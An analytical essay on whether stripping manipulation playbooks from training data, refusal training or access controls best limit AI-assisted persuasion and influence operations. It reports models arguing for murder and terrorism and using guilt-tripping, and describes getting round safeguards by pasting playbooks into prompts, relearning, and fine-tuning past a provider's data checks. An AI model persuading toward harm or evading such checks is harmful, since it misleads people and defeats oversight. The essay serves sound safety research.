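A model trained without a particular playbook can't suggest the playbook's steps to someone who doesn't know them. If a beginner asks how to run a network of fake accounts, a model trained on the playbook might mention steps the beginner would never have thought of, while a model trained without it can offer only general advice and guesses. An experienced operator would hardly notice the difference, because he already knows the steps.

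The gain should also be larger for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, or find a copy with them already removed. Either way, the playbook would still be missing unless the user put it back.

### Putting the playbook back

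The easiest way to give a model a playbook that was removed is to paste the text into the prompt, as operators in several documented cases did with their own instructions. A user who doesn't have the text can search the web for it or let the model search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little when it searches, since the person could have used the search engine without it. Removal is also less useful when anyone can find the playbook, because the model was revealing little that was secret.

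Users can also ask for the parts of a playbook separately, such as when people read social media, what makes an online profile look trustworthy and how spam filters work. These questions all have honest answers. But a beginner may not know which questions to ask, and would learn that from a good playbook.

The last way is relearning, which researchers have made harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the most heavily medical documents, which held a fifth of all tokens, and trained models with up to about a billion weights on the rest. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the models worse at predicting medical text while they kept learning everything else.

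They then retrained the models on medical papers until they could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. With filtering alone, the largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. With the extra steps, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Its predictions of ordinary text were hardly worse. These figures can't be compared with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because that test required correct answers to difficult questions.

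Resistance to relearning would help less with a playbook than with medicine. Anyone who has the playbook can paste it into the prompt, so they don't need to retrain the model. Resistance would matter mainly if someone collected many playbooks, trained a model on them and gave it to people who had none.

### How much of the work removal would affect

A simple calculation gives a sense of the possible gain. Let s be the share of a campaign's work that depends on the playbook, and r the share of operators who can restore it by one means or another. Then

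share of work affected = s × (1 − r).

The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that 40% of operators have the playbook, 30% of the others can find it by searching, 20% of those still without it can get it by asking for the parts, and 10% of the rest can use a retrained model. The share left without it is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.3,

so about 70% can restore it. If 20% of the work depends on it, removal affects 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the work. The table shows how the result changes with both numbers.

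| Share of the work that depends on the playbook | 95% can restore it | 70% can restore it | 20% can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% | 6% | 16% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 15% | 40% |

Even 6% may be too high, because the formula counts every operator equally and beginners probably run the smallest campaigns. Suppose 70 experienced operators reach 10,000 people each, while 30 beginners who can't restore the playbook reach 500 each. The beginners reach only 15,000 of the 715,000 people, or 2.1%. If a fifth of their work depends on the playbook, removing it affects about 0.4% of the people reached.

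The formula can also give too low a figure. If a platform closes a beginner's accounts within a day because he doesn't know how to avoid detection, he loses the whole campaign, however well the model writes his posts. Removal would then stop 30% of the campaigns in this example, although those campaigns would still account for only 2.1% of the people reached.

Whether any of this is worth doing depends on the cost. If c is the cost of removal, expressed as a share of the harm that these campaigns do, then removal pays when s × (1 − r) is greater than c, or

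r < 1 − c/s.

If 20% of the work depends on the playbook (s = 20%) and removal causes a 1% loss, removal is worthwhile as long as fewer than 95% of operators can restore the playbook. If the loss is 10%, the limit falls to 50%. If only 5% of the work depends on the playbook, a removal that causes a 10% loss is never worthwhile. This assumes that harm falls in proportion to the work affected, which is crude but good enough to compare cases.

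### When a narrow removal is worth doing

The case for narrow removal is that it would be easy and do little harm. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their whole training collection in about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and a developer who already filters for biology could add terms from playbooks fairly easily. Some defenders would lose a useful source, but the developer could restore their access. Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a database of the removed material for trusted users only. A bank's fraud investigator could then ask about a scam script that had been left out of the model's training data.

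Most secret material never reaches the training data, so there is usually nothing to remove. Removal is useful for leaked material that has become hard to find, because few operators could restore it. An example is an internal manual posted on a forum that later closed. A copy may survive in an old collection of web pages that developers still use for training. If half of a campaign's work depended on that manual and only 20% of operators could restore it, removing it would affect 40% of the work.

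Methods that change quickly are also hard to replace, but the model's copy soon goes out of date. Suppose a way of avoiding a platform's checks works for nine months after the developer collects the training text. If the developer releases the model six months after that collection and people use it for a year, removing the method protects people for only the first three months of that year, because the method no longer works after that.

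Attackers can often find details about a particular victim on the web, so filtering helps mainly when the details come from a leaked file that is no longer easy to reach.

A developer has a fair case for removing leaked manuals, recent evasion methods and leaked private records. The case is much weaker for public catalogues of tactics, which defenders use and anyone can download.

### What a broader filter would take with it

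Since so little of a campaign's work depends on playbooks, a developer who wanted a larger gain would have to remove abilities used in the rest of the work. That would mean filtering out persuasive text in general, or at least text that looks manipulative.

Persuasive text includes advertisements, political speeches and sermons, but also much of what therapists and teachers say. A counsellor who asks a smoker what he would do with the money he'd save by quitting is trying to change the smoker's behaviour. A teacher who warns a class that last year's pupils regretted skipping the practice paper is using fear and regret, probably for the class's own good. Novels contain many kinds of manipulation, and often show how it works and what it does to the victim.

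In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on a large mixed collection of text, leaving out one kind of source at a time, and tested them on 27 sets of questions. Leaving out books, about 7% of the collection, lowered average performance by 2.7% and performance on questions that require common sense by 6.5%. Leaving out academic writing or computer code, each a larger share of the collection, made almost no difference to the average.

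The books also had the most profane and toxic content of any source, although they scored well for quality. A filter that looked for threats, guilt and deceit would probably remove many of these books. The loss should still be smaller than in the experiment, which removed whole categories, because a careful filter would keep most cookery books and some novels.

A broad filter also gives its owner power over what a model can learn. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that lists of keywords can remove particular facts or historical events, while filters based on language models can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. A government that called its opponents' speeches manipulative could use the same filter to remove them from training text. If it also filtered text that other developers use for training, it could influence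 their models without those developers knowing. This objection also applies to a list of playbooks, but outsiders could check such a list much more easily than a classifier's judgement of what is manipulative.

Making a finished model unlearn a behaviour might avoid the need to remove whole books from its training data. After Tang and Khanna made models unlearn deception under pressure, those that lost the ability to keep secrets could still role-play, write fiction, play bluffing games and argue an assigned side. This is encouraging, though it covers only a narrow kind of deception.

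But even their best method had another drawback. When one model couldn't answer a question and a user suggested the correct answer, it agreed 82% of the time before unlearning and only 30% afterwards. It had learned to resist suggestions in general, which is safer only when the user is wrong.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A broad removal would destroy some persuasion that helps people. In 2024, experiments led by the psychologist Thomas Costello found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, a large effect for a conversation about a firmly held belief. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated which part of the conversation was responsible.

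In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4, which argued against the theory, and rated their confidence again. In the standard version, average confidence fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
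|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the model would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning made a clear difference. Without them, the model used more stories and wrote more about the harm that conspiracy theories do, which was much less effective. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects that it missed.

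The second experiment compared a conversation about the conspiracy theory with one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conspiracy conversation and by 1.4 after the unrelated one. A single message written for the participant had about 79% of the full conversation's effect.

These results suggest that a model that could no longer appeal to emotion could still debunk conspiracy theories quite well if it kept its factual knowledge. That is a reason to remove manipulative tactics, if a developer could find them. But the results also suggest that anything that damaged a model's factual knowledge would make it worse at correcting false beliefs.

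The same ability to argue can raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size was not significant. A removal that made the model worse at arguing in general would therefore reduce its ability to debunk conspiracy theories about as much as its ability to promote them.

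Removing the ability to persuade could also leave people with less help against other models. After the conversations that promoted a theory, the model corrected its own false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. A developer who removed this ability from its own models would lose that remedy, while an operator could still use someone else's model to spread the theory.

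Arguing against the theory also had a larger effect than arguing for it on what people said they would tell others. In another experiment with four newer models, 1,272 people wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to a model. When the model argued against the theory, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the models were told to argue for the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with three of them. It fell by 20.8 points with the fourth, GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instructions and argued against the theory. These were stated intentions, and people may behave differently with a real account.

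An instruction reduced harmful persuasion much more selectively than a general loss of persuasive ability could. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, not significantly different from the 12.9 points without the instruction. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases. With the instruction, it could still mislead people a little by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, and someone who wanted to promote a conspiracy theory would leave the instruction out.

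### Advice about vaccines

Health advice can change what people do as well as what they believe. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, tested a chatbot with 2,671 parents of girls at middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui, China. The HPV vaccine protects against the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and most parents there have to pay for it themselves. After two weeks, 7.1% of the parents with access to the chatbot had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters (most had only booked), compared with 1.8% of those without access.

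The chatbot doesn't seem to have persuaded unwilling parents. About seven in ten in each group were willing to vaccinate their daughters before and after, and the change in willingness did not differ significantly between the groups. But 49.1% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others. The chatbot group also learned more about the virus and became better at spotting rumours. The chatbot probably answered questions, most often about safety and side effects, that had kept willing parents from acting.

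A model without persuasive ability might still give much of this help, since a good deal of it was information. Leaflets might help just as much. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, a randomised trial from 2025, government materials raised parents' intention to get the same vaccine for their children by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no information. Two chatbots raised it by 0.48 and 0.33. So the loss from a broad removal would be small where good materials exist and people read them. It would be larger for people whose worries the leaflets don't address, or who wouldn't read one.

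### Recognising manipulation

People also ask models for help when they suspect someone is manipulating them. A woman might paste in messages from a man she met online and ask whether he is after her money. A model with no knowledge of romance scams might miss the warning signs and answer that he seems sincere.

Research on toxicity filters gives reason to worry about broader removal. Longpre and colleagues trained models on a large web collection after removing different amounts of toxic text. Heavier filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. On every recognition test, the best model was one trained after removing the least toxic text instead of the most toxic, which a safety filter would remove.

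The filter also affected performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. Removing only the most toxic 2% of the text had almost no effect on average performance, but removing 24% lowered it by 2.0%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Some of that loss may have come from training on less text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% raised performance by 1.7%.

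Li and colleagues later found the same pattern when they added text from 4chan to the training data instead of removing toxic text. The model got better at recognising toxic statements as the amount of 4chan text increased, up to the largest amount they tried. A moderate amount also improved its score on a general exam.

The results for medicine are more hopeful. Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier could tell medical words from other words almost as well from the internal activity of their filtered models as from that of an unfiltered model. The gap was smaller in larger models, though the filtered models were still poor at telling removed fields apart.

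Recognising manipulation in general is probably closer to recognising toxicity, because manipulative and toxic messages both use ordinary words. If a model were trained without manipulative messages, its training data would still include "I need you to trust me" many times, but mostly from people who deserved trust. Playbooks are more like medicine because they use specialist terms. A model trained without them might detect unfamiliar jargon about fake accounts in a document, yet be unable to tell an analyst which of two techniques the document described.

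None of these studies trained a model without manipulative text and then tested whether it could recognise manipulation, so the comparison with toxicity remains an inference. A developer could also avoid some of the loss by keeping a second, unfiltered model to screen messages. That would help a platform that looks for scams, but it would help the woman with the messages only if the model she was talking to consulted the second one when needed.

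### An experiment to measure the gain and the cost

Researchers could test both kinds of removal by training four models that differ only in their training text:

1. A model trained on all the text.
2. A model trained without playbooks.
3. A model trained without playbooks or anything else that a classifier judges to be manipulative.
4. A model trained on text from which the researchers have removed as much as for the third model, but at random.

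The fourth model controls for having less text. All four should have the same size, number of training steps and post-training, including refusal training. They would also need versions without refusals, since a test of a model's knowledge can't work if the model declines to answer.

A small trial should come first. Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights in less than 12 hours each on 16 high-end chips, and trained two on each mixture of text to see how much the results varied by chance. Models of this size could show whether filtering makes a model worse at recognizing manipulation. The main experiment would need a model with about 8 billion weights, because filtering can't reduce the persuasiveness of a model too small to persuade anyone. In the British experiments, an 8-billion-weight model shifted opinions by about 6 points.

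The test on people could follow Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. Each model would argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and participants would receive a correction afterwards if the model had misled them. A loss of 2 points, a third of the expected effect, would be worth detecting. *Just the Facts* had about 350 people in each of its two main groups, which was enough to detect a difference of 4.6 points. The number needed grows with the square of the precision:

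350 × (4.6 / 2)² ≈ 1,850 people per group.

The test would need nine groups, eight for the four models each arguing in two directions and one control group that talks about something else. That comes to nearly 17,000 people, far fewer than took part in the British experiments. The figure is rough because it assumes that answers vary as much as they did in the earlier experiment.

Operational knowledge needs a different test. Multiple-choice questions are risky because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the form of the options. A better test would ask beginners to plan a mock influence operation in an invented town with help from one of the models. Some would have only the model, some could also search the web, and some would also receive a playbook. Experienced investigators would score the plans without knowing which model had helped. Comparing the groups' scores would replace the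 invented values of s and r with measured ones.

The table lists the tests and how to interpret the results.

| Test | Result in favour of removal | Result against removal |
|---|---|---|
| Changing people's beliefs | Filtered models promote false theories less well but debunk them as well as before | No change, or an equal loss in both directions |
| Planning a pretend operation | Beginners' plans are much worse, even with web search | Plans are about as good, or web search closes the gap |
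| Planning with the playbook in the prompt | Plans are still worse | Plans become as good as with the unfiltered model |
| Relearning | Restoring the ability takes a lot of text that is hard to get | A few examples or easily found texts restore it |
| Recognising manipulation | Filtered models spot it and explain it as well as before | They miss more of it than the model with random removal |
| Ordinary work | Fiction, teaching, advice and keeping secrets are unaffected | Any of these gets worse |

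The relearning test should use playbooks, ordinary persuasive writing, and examples on subjects the removal never covered. When Tang and Khanna retrained their models on deceptive answers to ten new questions, deception returned to at least its original rate. Training designed to withstand this kind of attack worked against ten examples, but in one model it failed after 25.

A fifth model could test an alternative to removal by training on all the text plus documents that explain how particular manipulative messages work and why they are wrong. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried a similar approach to AI systems' behaviour, and found that filtering out text about AI gave at most a small benefit once the training data included artificial documents that portrayed AI favourably. If the fifth model recognised manipulation best and used it least, there would be little reason to remove manipulative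 text.

The results could easily support one removal but not the other. Based on the earlier evidence, the model without playbooks would probably persuade people as well as the unfiltered one but give beginners worse plans until they found a playbook. That would support narrow removal as a precaution that sacrifices little. The broader removal used for the third model would need a much larger effect to justify the greater loss of text. If that model lost no more persuasive power than the model with random removal, the filter would have removed many books without removing the ability.

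## What refusal training and rules on use do that removal cannot

When a developer removes knowledge from a model, every user loses it. Removing a laboratory protocol does little harm, because few honest users need one. But honest and dishonest persuaders often ask for nearly the same text. A developer who wants to help the honest ones and stop the dishonest ones needs safeguards that respond to the request or to the person making it.

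### The same message from a bank and from a swindler

Suppose a text message reads, "We have stopped a payment of £840 from your account. If you didn't make it, call us today on this number." The message is honest and useful if a bank sends it after stopping such a payment, but it is social engineering if a swindler sends it. The recipient matters too. Offering a free bet is ordinary advertising when it goes to most people, but it exploits someone the betting company knows is trying to give up gambling.

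Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, places requests like these in a grey zone, because their danger depends on who is asking and why. Unlearning can't take either into account. Refusal training can teach a model to respond to what users say about themselves, but they may be lying. Wybitul's examples are from biology, where a question about how antibodies recognise a virus could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to defeat a vaccine. The argument seems even stronger for persuasion, since far more of the requests are in the grey zone.

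The table shows what each kind of safeguard can take into account, using the bank message as the example.

| Safeguard | What it can take into account | Effect on the bank message |
|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge | Nothing about the request or the user | The bank and the swindler both get the message, or neither does |
| Refusal training | The conversation | The model refuses a user who admits to impersonating a bank |
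| Account monitoring | A user's requests over time | The company notices a user who wants the message in the names of twelve banks |
| Verified access | Who the user is | The company lets a bank's staff produce such messages in bulk |

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the extra information can be worth. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for messages of this kind comes from a swindler, and that a filter which reads only the text flags 90% of the swindlers' requests and 1% of the honest ones. By Bayes' rule,

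P(swindler | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%.

If the company refused every flagged request, more than 99% of the people it turned away would be honest. Suppose one flagged user has asked for the message in the names of twelve banks, and flagged swindlers are 1,000 times as likely to do this as flagged honest users. The probability that this user is a swindler rises to about 90%, high enough to justify suspending the account while someone investigates.

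### Models that refused to help but agreed to persuade

Refusal training protects people from harmful persuasion only if it covers persuasion, and in 2025 it often didn't. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade someone, not whether it succeeds. The eval can therefore test models on topics where persuading real people would be unethical.

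The test has 600 positions, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, undermining human control, and clear harms such as murder, torture and human trafficking. The tested model is told to persuade a user of one of these positions. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the position is between 0 and 20 out of 100. GPT-4o also judges whether each message attempts to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals.

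Three researchers labelled a sample of the messages, and GPT-4o's labels matched their majority label 84% of the time (a kappa of 0.66). Agreement was much higher than Jaipersaud and colleagues got on the type of appeal.

Every model argued for the harmless positions, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for any of the controversial ones. When the position was clearly harmful, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 cases, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in around 30%. GPT-4o-mini told a user that attacking pedestrians with a wrench could be a "wake-up call" for society. Some models, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, refused nearly all of the clearly harmful requests.

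The team then asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 harmful acts, and it refused every time. So it had learned to refuse to help a user plan a murder, but it often complied when asked to persuade someone else to commit one. Kowal and colleagues think developers' tests had largely overlooked incitement and radicalisation.

### What changed between versions

Kowal and colleagues told Google about the worst results. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) reports that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was already more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions than earlier versions. The improvement didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) gives results for three newer models.

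| Model | Attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Claude 4 Opus | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% to 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning effort | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning effort | About 25% |

The results for GPT and Claude show that a developer can nearly eliminate this behaviour, at least on the most extreme subjects. But the Gemini results show that it can return in the next version, so a later model from any of these companies may not behave like the one before it.

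These rates measure propensity. Gemini 3 Pro has the same knowledge at low and high reasoning effort, yet its rate of attempts differed by about 65 percentage points between the two settings. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clear harms, but they refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, so they evidently could still argue for a bad position.

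The test doesn't show how persuasive any of these models would be. A model that agrees to argue for terrorism may do it badly, and one that refuses might do it very well if someone removed its refusals. Google ran its own, less extreme tests of how Gemini 3 Pro affects people's beliefs. According to Kowal and colleagues, the odds of changing someone's belief were roughly double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the estimates were so uncertain that Google found no evidence that the newer model was more effective. Kowal and colleagues think the newer model is most likely more persuasive as well as more willing. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

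A model's refusals are also a poor guide to how it behaves once it has agreed to persuade someone. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built PersuSafety, a test with 472 unethical tasks, such as running a financial scam, and 100 neutral ones. They gave the tasks to eight models and looked for 15 unethical tactics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more of the unethical tasks than any other model, but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. The comparison is a little unfair because each model accepted different tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the scoring.

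The neutral tasks are more worrying, since a model has no reason to refuse them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had information about the listener's weaknesses, such as a tendency to feel guilty, its average score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28 out of 2. The listeners were language models, so the result may not carry over to people. But it suggests that developers need to train how models persuade as well as when they refuse.

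### How developers and regulators class the risk

Developers publish frameworks saying which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version also covered persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, saying the framework is only for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

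*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the other measures OpenAI now relies on: the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those investigations led OpenAI to ban the users behind the data centre campaign. A single comment about electricity bills would have looked innocent, but OpenAI could also see the users' other requests, including their work reports.

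The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. The second version dropped persuasion, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls the argument for doing so "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to respond to persuasion, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. The decision may not be final, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

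OpenAI has already included manipulation again in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and interference in elections. It also sets a lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It defines three levels of risk for weapons and for cyberattacks but none yet for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

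Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory capability level for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft of the weights as for models that could help with biological weapons. It doesn't recommend more because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

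The European Union treats the two dangers more alike. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess the most advanced models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards and assess it again. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules.

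The table compares how the companies' frameworks treat manipulation and biological and chemical weapons.

| Framework | Manipulation | Biological and chemical weapons | Filtering or unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Not tracked | Tracked, with two thresholds | Among the example safeguards for tracked areas |
| OpenAI, Governance | Covered, with no risk levels yet | Three risk levels | Not in the section on safety mitigations |
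| Google DeepMind | One exploratory level | One critical level and a lower one | Not among the example safeguards for misuse |

So neither company's framework names data filtering or unlearning as a measure against manipulation. OpenAI lists both as ways to erase "specific risk-enabling knowledge" in its tracked areas, alongside refusal training, monitoring, bans and identity checks. That list doesn't apply to persuasion, so it doesn't show that OpenAI considered removing knowledge of manipulation and rejected it. Google DeepMind's examples include refusal-style safety training, account moderation and user verification, but not filtering for either manipulation or biological weapons.

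The companies' definitions of the dangers are more informative. A model reaches OpenAI's first threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a beginner meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A developer can try to identify the knowledge the beginner lacks and remove it from the model. Google DeepMind defines its manipulation level by changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, which doesn't point to any particular knowledge. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code encourages developers to find methods that reduce a risk while keeping useful abilities, and gives the example of reducing biological risks without losing useful biomedical abilities.

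### Checking who the user is

Wybitul's proposal is to give people access to sensitive material according to who they are. It would work like this:

1. Experts sort sensitive material into categories by subject and risk.
2. The company decides what proof a user needs for each category, such as an identity check or a professional certificate.
3. A classifier checks which category the model's answer falls into.
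4. If the user lacks the proof, the system refuses and explains how to get access. In doubtful cases it may answer but keep a record for review.

The scheme would also make it harder to get a dangerous answer by asking a series of innocent-looking questions, because the user would need proof for those questions too. Wybitul puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user, and estimates that requiring one for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Nobody had tested the whole scheme when Wybitul proposed it.

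Persuasion would be harder to divide up in this way, because honest persuaders have no equivalent of the certificate a biologist can show for handling dangerous organisms. A company that demanded credentials for all persuasive writing would inconvenience people who want help with a job application or an apology to a neighbour. Knowing who users are also doesn't establish what they intend, since a licensed car dealer can still lie about a car's mileage.

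Identity checks fit some narrower uses better. A company could require identification from anyone who wants to run hundreds of social media accounts or send messages in bulk. The checks would also make it harder for a banned user to open another account.

Wybitul warns that linking names to requests creates a risk of surveillance, and that some honest users can't get the required documents. The surveillance risk would be particularly serious for political persuasion, because a company that identified everyone who asked for help with a leaflet against the government would have a list that the government might want.

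### Where these safeguards fail

Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, and sometimes from a model whose weights they don't have. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for customers, using a method designed to get past the service's checks on training data. GPT-4o refused between 9% and 39% of requests to argue for clear harms before the retraining, depending on the type of harm, and between 0% and 2% afterwards.

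Users can also disguise their purpose. The standard prompt in the Attempt to Persuade Eval told the model that it was taking part in research, which a dishonest user might also claim. Even when the team removed that sentence and another telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade the user on 75% of the clearly harmful topics. A better-trained model might refuse an openly harmful request but still write fifty separate comments about electricity bills, because each request looks harmless.

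Account monitoring could catch the fifty comments, but only if they all pass through a company that is watching. An operator can spread the requests over several accounts or companies, or run an open model on a private computer, where no company sees them and identity checks and bans have no effect. The European rules also leave gaps. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and a swindler doesn't need one of the most advanced models to write a message in the names of twelve banks.
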